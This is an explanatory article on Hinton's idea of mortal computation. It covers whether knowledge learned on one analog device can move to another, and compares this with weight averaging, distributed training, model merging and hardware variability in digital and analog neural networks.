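# Mortal computation: whether knowledge tied to one machine can be transferred to another

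## What it means for learned knowledge to be tied to its hardware

Mortal computation is computation whose learned settings are useful only on the physical device that learned them, so the knowledge is lost when the device fails. Ordinary computation is called immortal because a program or trained AI model is stored as a file that can run on any compatible machine. Computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton introduced these terms in 2022 when describing a possible future kind of computer that would use very little power and whose individual machines would differ slightly from one another. Brains already work this way, since nobody can load one person's synapses into another person's head.

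### Neural networks and their weights

A neural network is a very large arithmetic formula, loosely modelled on the brain, with many adjustable numbers in it. Scellier (2021), in *A deep learning theory for neural networks grounded in physics*, describes the usual building block. Each artificial neuron *i* has an activity *a*ᵢ, which is a single number, and each connection from neuron *j* to neuron *i* has a strength *w*ᵢⱼ. The neuron multiplies every incoming activity by the strength of its connection, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function σ:

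*a*ᵢ = σ( Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ *a*ⱼ )

The connection strengths are the network's weights. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activities of one layer feed the next. A colour photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels enters the first layer as three million numbers, and the last layer gives an answer such as "cat" or "dog". Whatever the network has learned about recognising cats is in the weights, not in rules written by a programmer.

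Training finds good values for a network's weights, which start out random. The training program runs the network on examples, measures how wrong the outputs are (the loss) and changes the weights to reduce the loss. In a 2025 WBUR radio interview, *The ‘Godfather of AI’ says we can’t afford to get it wrong*, Hinton described the basic problem as deciding whether to increase or decrease the strength of a connection. The standard solution is backpropagation, which works backwards through the network's formula to calculate how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. The program then changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Backpropagation requires the formula itself, which is a problem for analog hardware.

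After training, the weights normally stay fixed and people run the model on new inputs, which is called inference. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion weights, and *Physical Foundation Models* (Wright, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the number in the largest current models at about a trillion.

### Digital and analog machines

A digital computer represents numbers as strings of binary digits and follows a list of instructions. Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* that an analog computer represents a number by the size of a physical quantity, such as a voltage, and that each component performs one mathematical operation. They compare the two on a simple equation for decay, d*x*/d*t* = −λ*x*. The digital program starts at *x* = 1 and applies a small correction a hundred times for each unit of time. The analog version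 connects a multiplier and an integrator, a component that accumulates its input over time, in a loop. The voltage in the loop decays, and its value at any moment is the solution for *x* at that time.

Neural networks suit analog hardware because they mostly multiply and add. The current through a conductor equals the voltage across it times its conductance, and currents add where wires meet. A grid of adjustable conductances can therefore compute the sum in the neuron formula directly, with the conductances serving as the weights. *Training of Physical Neural Networks* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "physical neural network" for any trainable system of this sort in which at least part of the computation is analog. Researchers have built them from electronics, optics and mechanical parts. In some, the material transforms the input in whatever way it naturally does, instead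 of following the digital formula, and the experimenters train that transformation.

Whether learned knowledge can be copied from one machine to another depends on how the machines handle small physical differences. In a digital circuit, a voltage slightly above the nominal level for a 1 still counts as a 1, so the difference disappears at the next step. In an analog circuit, the voltage itself represents the number, so a conductance that is 3% too high gives a product that is 3% too high, and the error passes through the network.

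### Hinton's argument

In the lecture abstract *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton writes that people designed digital computers so that a person could tell them exactly what to do. This only works if every machine of a given type responds to an instruction in the same way, which requires high energy use and precise fabrication. That uniformity also lets the same model run on physically different pieces of hardware. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023) reproduces the abstract of his May 2023 lecture "Two Paths to Intelligence", which makes the case in nearly the same words.

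A machine that learns what to do has less need for uniform hardware. If training adjusts the whole device until its outputs are right, a conductance that is 3% off does no harm, because the other settings adapt to it. A device's quirks may even be useful. Hinton therefore proposes that engineers could give up the separation of software from hardware and use very low-power analog circuits whose behavior varies from one device to the next.

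The learned settings fit only one device, so the knowledge is lost when that device fails. A newer analog computer can acquire the knowledge by learning to mimic the older one's outputs (a form of what machine-learning researchers call distillation), but Hinton describes this as "a slow and painful process". Copies of a digital model can share what they learn much faster by averaging their weight changes. Hinton concludes from this that big digital systems are probably much better learners than brains, and he then raises a concern about control.

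Current hardware clearly wastes energy. Digital computers keep memory and processor apart, and according to *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (2026), moving a large model's data between them takes roughly a hundred times as much energy as the arithmetic. Scellier compares digital hardware with the brain, which runs on about 20 watts. Training BERT, a language model that is small by present standards, took 1,500 kilowatt-hours, about as much as a brain uses in nine years.

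But much of the waste comes from moving data, and engineers can reduce that without making the computation mortal. Wright and colleagues describe a chip from the startup Taalas with an 8-billion-parameter language model wired permanently into its digital circuits. It reportedly uses about a tenth of the power of a graphics processor running the same model, and the factory can make any number of identical chips. *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* puts the energy saving from analog arithmetic at more than 37% over equivalent digital logic, which is useful but far smaller than the brain's advantage. Wright and colleagues expect analog hardware to improve efficiency by orders of magnitude, based on rough calculations. Hinton's argument depends on the more specific claim that letting devices differ is much cheaper than making them match, but his abstracts give no figure for this.

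The proposal also needs a learning algorithm that can exploit a device's analog properties without a good model of them. Backpropagation in its usual form does not qualify because it computes its corrections from a formula, and nobody has the exact formula for an idiosyncratic device. *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (Ororbia, Mali and colleagues, 2024) surveys the alternatives, including "forward-only" methods that adjust connections using only ordinary runs of the network. Momeni and colleagues found in 2024 that no such method had matched backpropagation in scale and performance. Hinton concedes this and counts it as another advantage of digital machines.

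### A notation for portable knowledge

Momeni and colleagues write a physical neural network as a function of its input and its adjustable parameters. Adding a term for the individual device makes the role of the hardware explicit:

*y* = *F*(*x*; θ, *d*)

Here *x* is the input, *y* is the output, and θ is everything that training adjusts, which means weights in a digital machine and conductances or other physical settings in an analog one. The symbol *d* stands for the properties of the device that training does not set, such as the true gain of each amplifier. Knowledge is portable between devices A and B when the same settings give nearly the same outputs on both, so that *F*(*x*; θ, *d*_A) ≈ *F*(*x*; θ, *d*_B) for the inputs that matter.

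A toy device with one learned setting, θ, shows how knowledge learned on one machine can fail on another. The device outputs *y* = *d*θ*x*, where *d* varies between devices, and its task is to double the input *x*. Device A has *d* = 0.8, so training it gives θ = 2.5 and it outputs 2*x* as required. Device B has *d* = 1.1, so with the same θ it outputs 2.75*x*, which is 37.5% too large. B would have learned the task equally well if it had been trained separately, with a different θ.

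Even on digital machines, copies of a model behave only nearly the same way. OhmyNews' *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가*, a Korean critique of Hinton, disputes his claim that digital copies do "exactly" the same thing. Differences in how processors round long numbers, or in driver versions, often make the same weights produce slightly different results. The objection is correct, but it barely weakens Hinton's argument, because such rounding differences seldom keep a copied model from doing its job, whereas an error of 37.5% would.

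### Kleiner's definition and its two readings

Portability as defined above comes in degrees, but Kleiner (2024), in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, classifies computations as either mortal or immortal. His paper concerns consciousness, but the definition does not depend on that subject. It builds on the idea of an instruction set, the list of basic operations that every processor in a given family must be able to perform. Manufacturers can build the circuits however they like as long as the operations give the right results, and programmers can ignore the circuits. Kleiner calls a computation immortal if one can assemble all of it from some class of reference operations, like those in an instruction set, by putting them in order and feeding the results of some into others. A computation is mortal if no such class exists. In the notation above, the specification of an immortal computation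 does not include *d*.

This definition states only what mortal computation is not, and Kleiner sees two ways to complete it. On what he calls the epistemic reading, a mortal computation is an ordinary computation that no outside programmer fully knows. The device computes some definite *F*, but people don't know the value of *d*. On the ontic reading, the hardware does something that breaks the constraints of a Turing machine, Alan Turing's idealised computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a fixed table of rules. For instance, the hardware's memory might change without being written to. Hinton's 2022 text has phrases that support each reading.

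The epistemic reading leaves copying possible in principle. If engineers can measure both devices well enough to know *d*_A and *d*_B, they can calculate what A would output for any input and search for settings θ_B that make B do the same. In the toy example, θ_B is 2 ÷ 1.1, or about 1.82, so the knowledge is transferred even though the stored number changes. Transfer can still fail if no setting of B reproduces A's behaviour or if the measurements are too poor. *Metadevices that compute* (2026) makes transfer conditional on the software model representing the physical device accurately enough. *Model-free front-to-end training of a large high performance laser neural network* (2025) lists practical difficulties with such models: they take a lot of data, every device needs its own, and they need retraining as the hardware drifts. Engineers must also measure *d*_A before A fails, because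 nobody can measure it afterwards and a stored list of A's settings is of little use without it.

But the epistemic reading is hard to reconcile with the rest of Kleiner's paper. He assumes that programmers can write a program for any Turing computation, and that all programs are immortal. A Turing computation with some unknown device properties would then be immortal even if no one ever wrote it down. If the epistemic reading is right, "mortal" describes what people know and how hard it would be to learn more, not a separate kind of computation.

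The ontic reading is a less serious obstacle to copying than it sounds. Kleiner distinguishes the process a machine carries out from the function it computes, and a copy only has to match the function, to some finite accuracy. Bournez, who wrote the theoretical part of the overview by Ulmann and colleagues, reports that analog machines can compute exactly what Turing machines can if their computations must withstand small disturbances. Some idealised analog machines appear more powerful, but only because they use infinitely precise numbers, which no real device has. A digital computer could therefore reproduce the outputs of a real analog device given a good enough description of it, though perhaps slowly.

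Ororbia and Friston (2023), in *Mortal Computation*, use the term more broadly, for systems that act to keep themselves in existence. The five requirements in their definition include a boundary between the system and its surroundings, something like a metabolism, and hardware and software designed together. Their examples include brain organoids and xenobots, which are small self-healing machines made of frog cells. An analog chip that has its own peculiar settings but does nothing to keep itself in existence would be mortal in Hinton's sense but not in theirs.

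### Moving knowledge and pooling it

Today's leading AI models run on digital hardware, and their weights are portable. Wright and colleagues report that the largest programmable grids of analog conductances hold about a million parameters each, and that a chip with several grids holds fewer than 100 million. A trillion-parameter model would need more than 10,000 such chips. Momeni and colleagues call physical neural networks a niche field of small laboratory demonstrations. Large-scale mortal AI is a proposal, and the evidence about it comes from small devices and simulations.

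Hinton's argument raises two questions about such machines, and they can have different answers. One is whether the knowledge in one machine can move to another, by copying the settings, by working out new settings from measurements, or by teaching. The other is whether many machines that learn from different data can pool the results, so that each has what all of them learned. Pooling by averaging requires more than a single transfer does, because a given change in θ must have nearly the same effect on every machine throughout training, even as analog devices drift. Engineers might well be able to save the knowledge of one ageing analog computer by having it teach another, and still have no practical way to combine what a thousand of them learn each day. Hinton's claim that digital machines are the better learners depends mainly on pooling.

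## How digital copies pool what they learn by sharing weights

AI developers already pool learning in the way Hinton describes whenever they train a large model. One processor would take far too long to read all the training text, so developers use data-parallel training, in which they run many copies of the model side by side and give each copy different text. All the copies start with the same weights. Each one calculates how its own examples would change every weight, the copies average those changes, and every copy applies the average. The copies then have identical weights again and go on to new examples.

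### Averaging the changes at every step

Suppose *M* copies share the weights θ. Copy *m* reads a batch of examples and uses backpropagation to calculate a gradient *g*ₘ, which lists how fast the average loss on the batch rises with each weight. Every copy then makes the same update:

θ_new = θ − η · (1/*M*) Σₘ *g*ₘ

Here η is the learning rate, a small number that sets how far the weights move in one step.

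A model with a single weight, which predicts *y* = *wx*, can show the procedure. Its loss on one example is ½(*wx* − *y*)², so its gradient is (*wx* − *y*)*x*. Two copies start at *w* = 1 with a learning rate of 0.1. Copy 1 reads the example *x* = 1, *y* = 3 and computes a gradient of (1 − 3) × 1 = −2. Copy 2 reads *x* = 2, *y* = 4 and computes (2 − 4) × 2 = −4. The average is −3, so both copies move to *w* = 1.3. A single machine that read both examples would average the same two gradients and also arrive at 1.3.

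The match is exact because the gradient of an average loss is the average of the individual gradients. If the copies read batches of equal size, the mean of their gradients is the gradient over all the examples. If the batches differ in size, the copies weight the average by the number of examples. A thousand copies that read a thousand examples each therefore take the same step as one machine that reads a million. This only works if every copy calculates its gradient at the same θ, because a gradient gives the right direction only from the weights at which it was calculated.

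The copies have to exchange one number per weight at every step. For a model with 10 billion weights at two bytes each, that is 20 gigabytes per copy per step, over thousands of steps. The copies also have to wait for one another. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google DeepMind and Google Research, estimates how much time very large systems lose to this waiting. In its simulation of 2.4 million chips, each of which fails about once a year, a training run that stops for every failure does useful work only 18% of the time.

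### Letting the copies drift apart between exchanges

Copies can communicate less if each trains alone for a while before they average their weights. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, developed this idea for mobile phones, whose data is often too private or too bulky to upload. A server sends the current model to the phones, each phone trains it for several steps on its own data, and the server averages the resulting weights. This method, called federated averaging, needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication than averaging at every step.

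If the copies take more than one step before averaging their weights, the result is no longer equivalent to training on the combined data. In the one-weight example, after two steps copy 1 reaches 1.38 and copy 2 reaches 1.64, and their average is 1.51. Averaging after each step would have given 1.525. That error is small, but it grows the longer the copies train separately. If each trains until it fits its own example perfectly, copy 1 ends at 3 and copy 2 at 2. Their average is 2.5, but the best single weight for both examples is 2.2.

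Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted federated averaging to language models. Each copy trains for *H* steps on its own share of the data. The system then works out how far each copy has moved from the common starting weights θ_old, and averages those movements:

Δ = (1/*M*) Σₘ (θ_old − θₘ)

θ_new = OuterOpt(θ_old, Δ)

If the second line just subtracts Δ from θ_old, the new weights are the average of the copies' weights. DiLoCo instead treats Δ as a gradient and applies momentum, which adds part of the earlier movements to the current one. This gives a much better model than plain averaging. With eight copies on C4, a large public collection of web text, Douillard and colleagues matched the performance of ordinary data-parallel training while communicating 500 times less.

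Exchanging less often reduces the total traffic, but all of it still arrives in bursts. A later version spreads the traffic out by dividing the weights into fragments and exchanging them at different steps. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* uses 24 fragments and exchanges each one every 24 steps, so one is always in transit. The copies also no longer wait for one another. A central program merges whatever updates have arrived, and failed copies catch up later. The team trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) with eight copies and about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. The model averaged 69.8% on a set of text benchmarks, against 70.1% for data-parallel training, and 58.8% on vision benchmarks, against 58.7%. Models of 2 and 9 billion parameters also did about as well as their data-parallel counterparts.

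Other groups have trained models over ordinary internet connections. With their method, SparseLoCo, the copies exchange fewer, smaller messages. As *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026) describes it, each copy sends only its largest weight changes and keeps a running total of the rest, so a small change that keeps recurring eventually becomes large enough to send. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) reports a 72-billion-parameter run with up to 20 copies and an exchange every 30 steps, about seven times the scale of the largest earlier run of this kind. *Covenant-72B* (2026) gives results for a model of the same size, trained by participants who could join and leave at will and earned rewards for contributing. It calls the model "broadly competitive" with models of similar scale from conventional data centres. The comparison models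 include LLaMA-2, from 2023, so this is evidence that pooling over slow links works at scale, but not that it produces a leading model.

These savings have drawbacks. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) argues that DiLoCo's averages are of lower quality because the copies have drifted apart. According to *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), each exchange resets the disagreement between copies to zero, and training may become unstable if exchanges fail. The Google team also found that merging updates from too few copies at a time was harmful. In a test with a 2-billion-parameter model, the average vision score fell from 37.6% to 25.7% when the central program merged updates as soon as a single copy sent its own. Waiting briefly for more copies brought the score back to 37.0%.

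So copies can train apart for a few dozen steps and still pool their learning well, provided that they keep returning to common weights.

### Why separately trained networks cannot simply be averaged

Two networks that never shared their weights can't pool what they have learned simply by combining those weights, even if they have the same design, learn the same task equally well and run on perfect hardware. This is because a network's neurons have no fixed order.

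Take a network with one input *x* and two neurons between input and output. Each neuron multiplies *x* by a weight and replaces a negative result with zero, and the output is a weighted sum of the two:

*y* = *v*₁ max(0, *w*₁*x*) + *v*₂ max(0, *w*₂*x*)

Network A below computes the absolute value of *x*, using its first neuron for positive inputs and its second for negative ones. Network B is the same network with the two neurons swapped.

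| Network | *w*₁ | *w*₂ | *v*₁ | *v*₂ | Output for *x* = 3 | Output for *x* = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| B | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Average of A and B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A and B give the same output for every input, but averaging their weights produces a network that always outputs zero. Averaging works only if the weight at a given position has the same role in both networks. The random starting weights largely determine which neuron takes on which role during training, so two separate runs will almost never produce the same arrangement.

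The *d* neurons in a layer can be arranged in *d*! orders (*d* × (*d* − 1) × … × 1) without changing the network's outputs. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa count about 10^55,109 equivalent orders for ResNet50, a standard image-recognition network, in *Git Re-Basin* (2022), compared with around 10^82 atoms in the observable universe.

Researchers measure how badly averaging fails by moving in a straight line from one network's weights to the other's and recording the loss on the way. The loss barrier is the highest loss on that line minus the mean loss of the two networks:

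barrier = max over λ of *L*((1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B) − ½(*L*(θ_A) + *L*(θ_B)), with λ between 0 and 1

The plain average is at λ = ½. If the barrier is close to zero, the two networks have a property called linear mode connectivity, and averaging them is safe.

Reordering a network's neurons doesn't change what the network does, so one can try to reorder network B to line up with network A before averaging them. Ainsworth and colleagues' fastest method goes through B layer by layer, picks the order that makes its weights most similar to A's, and repeats until nothing changes. It takes seconds to a few minutes and needs no training data. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, this removed the barrier between two ResNets, but only when the networks were much wider than normal. On ImageNet, a larger and harder collection, their methods cut the barrier by 67%.

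They also tried merging networks trained on different data, which is closer to what Hinton has in mind. They divided the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 so that one network saw mostly the first 50 and the other mostly the last 50. The aligned average had a lower loss on the full range of classes than either network, but it did not beat both on accuracy. It was also worse than a network trained on all the data. Merging many networks is harder still. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) points out that the original method for merging more than two networks aligns each one with the average of the others, which may be a bad network. The paper proposes merging in pairs, which takes more computation.

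Very wide networks can be merged without reordering their neurons, as *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) found. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai, 2026) explains why. When two networks' weights are averaged, each network's weights also act on the other's signals, which causes interference. In a wide enough network the interference almost cancels, and both computations run side by side in the merged network. Their signals shrink at every layer, so in a ten-layer network the final outputs are 512 times smaller than the mean of the two originals. Rescaling corrects this without changing which answer ranks first. But the widths needed were extreme, such as 16 times normal for one image network. Ito and colleagues reduce the width needed by choosing the neuron order that causes the least interference. This let them merge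 a network trained on handwritten digits with one trained on pictures of clothing, which matching neurons by weight similarity struggles to do.

These are small image classifiers. Language models use the transformer design, in which whole sets of internal signals can be rotated, as well as neurons reordered, without changing the output, so there is more to line up. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, tested pairs of public models with up to 7 billion parameters. They measured language models by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, so lower is better. Two versions of Pythia-6.9B scored about 13 each on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Averaging their weights directly gave a model that scored 558, while aligning them first brought the score down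 to 15.7.

That is a large improvement, but it required more than reordering. Matching by weight similarity barely helped, and for the 1-billion-parameter Pythia the barrier rose slightly, from 4.60 to 4.75. Li and Shen instead trained the alignment to lower the loss of the merged model, which took about a day on four graphics processors for the largest models. The method worked less well on OLMo-7B. The barrier fell from 8.10 to 1.53, but the midpoint had a perplexity of about 52, compared with 11 or 12 for the original models.

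The Pythia figures probably flatter the method, since Li and Shen trained the alignment on WikiText and measured perplexity on WikiText too. A blend with 90% of one Pythia-6.9B model and 10% of the other scored 9.7, better than either original, which suggests that the alignment partly adapted the models to Wikipedia's style. On other tasks the merged models lost a lot. Pythia-1B answered 83.9% of the questions in SciQ, a science quiz, but the aligned average managed only 64.4%. (The plain average got 35.5%.)

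Models that start from the same trained weights are much easier to average. Ainsworth and colleagues cite work in which averaging many fine-tuned (further trained) versions of one model gave the best ImageNet results at the time, though they also cite cases where averaging fails after fine-tuning. DiLoCo relies on the same advantage, because its copies return to common weights at every exchange, which leaves little time for corresponding neurons to develop different functions.

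Models therefore need more than portable weights to pool what they learn. Each Pythia model's weights run on any suitable computer, so its knowledge is immortal in Hinton's sense, but averaging two Pythia models' weights does not transfer what one has learned to the other. The models need a shared training history or a computationally demanding alignment, which still loses knowledge.

### Do deployed copies share what they learn at once?

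Hinton sometimes claims more for sharing than weight averaging during training would justify. OhmyNews quotes him as saying that digital agents "can share what they know instantly", as if 10,000 people all automatically knew whatever one of them learned. The newspaper's columnist objects that today's language models don't learn from the people who talk to them, because their weights stay fixed between releases. A chatbot that seems to learn about its user has stored earlier conversations as text and adds that text to its input when it answers.

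This is a fair correction to the picture of chatbots around the world teaching one another in real time. But Hinton makes a more careful claim in his written abstract, where thousands of digital agents look at different datasets and average their weight changes. That is data-parallel training, in which after every step, or every few dozen steps, each copy gets what the others have learned. The copies that people use get it later, when the developer releases a new version and copies the new weights to every server.

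The delay is also a choice about how to run the models, since digital hardware doesn't require fixed weights. McMahan and colleagues designed federated averaging so that phones could learn from their users' data and pool the results, although their paper tested it on four existing datasets. The columnist doubts that chatbots could do the same, partly because two servers might compute opposite changes to the same weight, but averaging resolves such conflicts. If one server computes a change of +0.3 and the other −0.1, both apply +0.1, the same change a single machine would make if it had seen both sets of data. His other worries are harder to answer. Learning from conversations would take a great deal of extra computing, and someone would have to filter out jokes, errors and deliberate attempts to mislead the model. Pooling makes the filtering problem worse, because a bad lesson from one conversation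 would affect every copy.

### When the same weights give different answers

Recent experiments found that differences between digital copies are much easier to notice than one might expect, so the columnist's complaint about the word "exactly" is worth considering.

The differences in results come from rounding. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A graphics processor adds up thousands of products for every neuron, and different processor models add them in different orders. *TOPLOC* (2025) lists further causes, including software versions and the way engineers split a model across several processors.

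Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran three language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on three types of Nvidia processor. They used the same weights and prompts on each processor and always had the model pick the most probable next token, which removes deliberate randomness. The text still differed between at least two of the processors for 31% to 100% of problems, depending on the model and the set of questions.

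Rounding errors are usually much smaller than the gap between the scores of the best and second-best tokens. But at about 1% of positions the top two are nearly tied, and a small error can reverse their order. A long answer has thousands of positions, so it will probably contain at least one reversal. The model then continues from different text, and the rest of the answer may be completely different.

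Copies that produce different text can still be about equally accurate. The evidence comes mainly from *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), which compared 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. Accuracy on AIME'24, a mathematics competition, varied by as much as 9 percentage points, and the length of an answer by as much as 9,000 tokens. However, AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so 9 points is fewer than three problems. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the paper's measure of spread in accuracy was at most 1.6%, compared with up to 8.4% on AIME'24. The copies work through individual problems differently but do about equally well overall, as one would expect if rounding decides near-ties and leaves the model's knowledge intact.

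Engineers can also remove the differences, at some loss of speed. Cooper and colleagues wrote replacement software that performs every addition in the network's main matrix calculations in a fixed order and avoids the processors' specialised matrix units, whose internal rounding varies between generations. The results of those calculations then matched to the last bit on all three processors. In complete runs, only one of the twelve combinations of model and question set still showed a difference between processors, in 0.08% of its problems. Cooper and colleagues traced this difference to a part of the model they had not rewritten.

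Rounding matters even less for pooling than it does for answers. The copies send each other weight changes as digital numbers, which arrive unaltered, and each exchange brings them back to the same stored weights before small errors can build up. The Google team trained one 2-billion-parameter model on two generations of its own chips at once, with four copies on each generation. The slowest copies ran 18% behind the fastest, and the team deliberately added further speed differences. The model's average text score was 55.3%, compared with 54.4% when the copies on the same mixture of chips waited for one another at every exchange. The two types of chip clearly could learn together, but the experiment had no control run on a single type of chip, so it can't rule out a small loss from mixing hardware.

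## Why settings learned on one analog device fail on another

Two analog devices of the same design may give results that differ by several percent in every operation. The settings learned on one device include corrections for its faults, and those corrections cause errors on another device, which has different faults. Copies of a digital model on different processors, by contrast, give results that differ only through rounding, and engineers can remove those differences too.

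### Where the differences come from

Grids of adjustable conductances often use memristors, electrical components that keep their conductance when the power is off. Engineers set the conductance with voltage pulses. According to *Physical Neural Networks with Self-Learning Capabilities* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2024), the pulses may leave the conductance slightly off its target, the conductance fluctuates and drifts afterwards, and a memristor can be reprogrammed only a limited number of times.

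Small errors in the conductances can matter a lot, because a neuron adds positive and negative contributions that nearly cancel. Suppose 100 memristors feed one neuron and each supplies one unit of current, 51 of them positive and 49 negative, so the correct total is 2 units. If every current is off by a random 10%, the errors partly cancel and typically add up to about 1 unit (10% times the square root of 100). That is half of the correct total, even though it is only 1% of the 100 units of current feeding the neuron.

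Photonic circuits compute with light, and their outputs depend on how waves from different paths line up. The chip's refractive index determines how fast each wave travels. For infrared light with a wavelength of 1.55 micrometres, an index difference of 0.0001 shifts a wave by almost two-thirds of a wavelength over one centimetre. A shift of half a wavelength is enough to make two waves cancel when they should reinforce each other.

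In *Lithography-free in situ photonic inverse design*, Zhao, Stein and colleagues (2026) used a chip with about 10,000 regions whose refractive index they could change by up to 0.0017 by projecting a pattern of light onto it. Their model's predictions matched the chip only after they added fixed background distortions to the model. They don't know what causes these distortions, and damaged edges or misalignment alone can't explain them.

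Light also leaks into the wrong outputs, which engineers call crosstalk. Zhao and colleagues measured it after training the chip for several tasks. The worst leak was about 0.2% of the power when the chip rearranged four beams, about 5% when it rearranged eight, and about 14% when it separated two infrared wavelengths.

The neurons in analog neuron chips are made of transistors, and the most energy-efficient designs run these at voltages so low that the current depends exponentially on the voltage. A typical transistor in this range passes ten times as much current for every extra 80 millivolts or so. If two transistors differ by 10 millivolts in the voltage at which they turn on, one passes a third more current than the other. Temperature also changes the currents, so even a single chip may behave differently from one day to the next. Momeni and colleagues consider this instability one of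 the biggest obstacles to using physical neural networks outside the laboratory, since drift and temperature changes spoil both training and later use.

### Two devices and one task

The toy device from the first section, which multiplies its input by a fixed gain and a learned setting, also shows why averaging fails. Device A now has a gain of 1.2 and device B a gain of 0.8. The task is to output 0.6 when the input is 1. Training gives A a setting of 0.5 and B a setting of 0.75.

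| Setting | Output on A | Output on B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (learned on A) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.75 (learned on B) | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 0.625 (average of the two) | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0.577 (best shared setting) | 0.69 | 0.46 |

Each device needs its own setting, and the average of the two settings is wrong on both. Averaging separately trained digital networks also fails, but their neurons are in different orders, and reordering them to match before averaging helps. Reordering can't help with these two devices because they have nothing to reorder.

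Averaging the gradients at every step, as digital copies do, would also fail. Both devices would end up with the compromise in the last row, which has the smallest total squared error. No single setting can be right for both, because 1.2 times the setting and 0.8 times it can't both equal 0.6.

The devices could instead keep their own settings and share only the changes. Suppose A is at 0.5 and B at 0.75, and the target output changes to 0.9. A has to raise its setting by 0.25 and B by 0.375, so the correct change for one device is slightly wrong for the other. If both apply the average change of 0.3125, A outputs 0.975 and B outputs 0.85.

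### A circuit that evolved on one chip

In 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex presented a circuit whose behaviour depended on physical details that no designer had planned. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes how he used a field-programmable gate array, a digital chip whose logic cells a computer can rewire by loading a string of bits. He used a corner of 10 by 10 cells, which took 1,800 bits to configure. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at a high voltage for one and a low voltage for the other. This was difficult because the chip had no clock and its cells react roughly 100,000 times faster than the tones repeat.

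Thompson used a genetic algorithm, which starts with random candidates and repeatedly recombines and mutates the better ones. The program loaded each of 50 bit strings into the real chip, played the tones and scored the string by how much the average output voltage differed between tones. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit's output looked perfect on an oscilloscope. The run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

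The circuit needed only 32 of the 100 cells, and it used them as analog components with continuously varying voltages, not as logic gates. Some of the 32 had no wired path to the output, but when Thompson held one of these at a constant value, the circuit worked less well, and in one case barely worked. He suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

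The circuit worked perfectly over the range of about ten degrees, centred on 31 °C, in which it had evolved. Thompson then heated the chip to 43.0 °C with a light bulb and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows. At each temperature, the output flickered for one of the two tones.

Thompson tested how closely the circuit was tied to its hardware by loading the final population of 50 into a different region of the same chip. The previously best circuit's score fell by about 7%. Another member of the population scored within 0.1% of perfect in the new region, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. When he moved the new population back to the original corner, its best circuit also got worse, but another one worked perfectly.

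The bits were easy to copy, but they produced a different circuit in another region of the chip. The loss in performance was fairly mild, and the repair took 2% as many generations as the original run, which suggests that settings from one device can be a good starting point for training another. However, the experiment used only one chip, and separate chips would probably differ more than two regions of the same chip.

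### Why an accurate simulation was not enough

Evolving settings on the device is far too slow for large networks, since even 1,800 bits took weeks. Offline training is much faster. Engineers build a digital twin of the device, train it by backpropagation on an ordinary computer and load the resulting settings into the hardware. *Beyond Silicon* (Fischer, Ay and colleagues, 2026) identifies the "reality gap" as the main limitation, meaning that training may fit the settings to quirks of the simulation that the device lacks.

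The gap can ruin the result even if the twin is very good, as Wright, Onodera and colleagues (2022) found in *Deep physical neural networks trained with backpropagation*. They built a network out of laser pulses. In each layer, a pulse shaper sets the strength of each colour in a short infrared pulse, with some colours carrying the input and others the trainable settings. The pulse then passes through a crystal that mixes the colours and produces blue light, whose spectrum is the layer's output and becomes the next layer's input. The network had five layers and about 250 physical settings, and its task was to recognise which of seven vowels a person had spoken from 12 numbers describing the sound.

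The digital twin was a neural network that the team had trained on measured inputs and outputs. It typically predicted each number in the output to within 1–2%, and the team also added a model of the system's noise. When they loaded settings from this simulation into the real system, it recognised at most about 40% of the vowels, compared with 14% for guessing. An earlier version of the paper, *Deep physical neural networks enabled by a backpropagation algorithm* (2021), describes the final accuracy as "barely distinguishable from random guessing". Physics-aware training, which includes the real device in the training, reached 93% on the same hardware.

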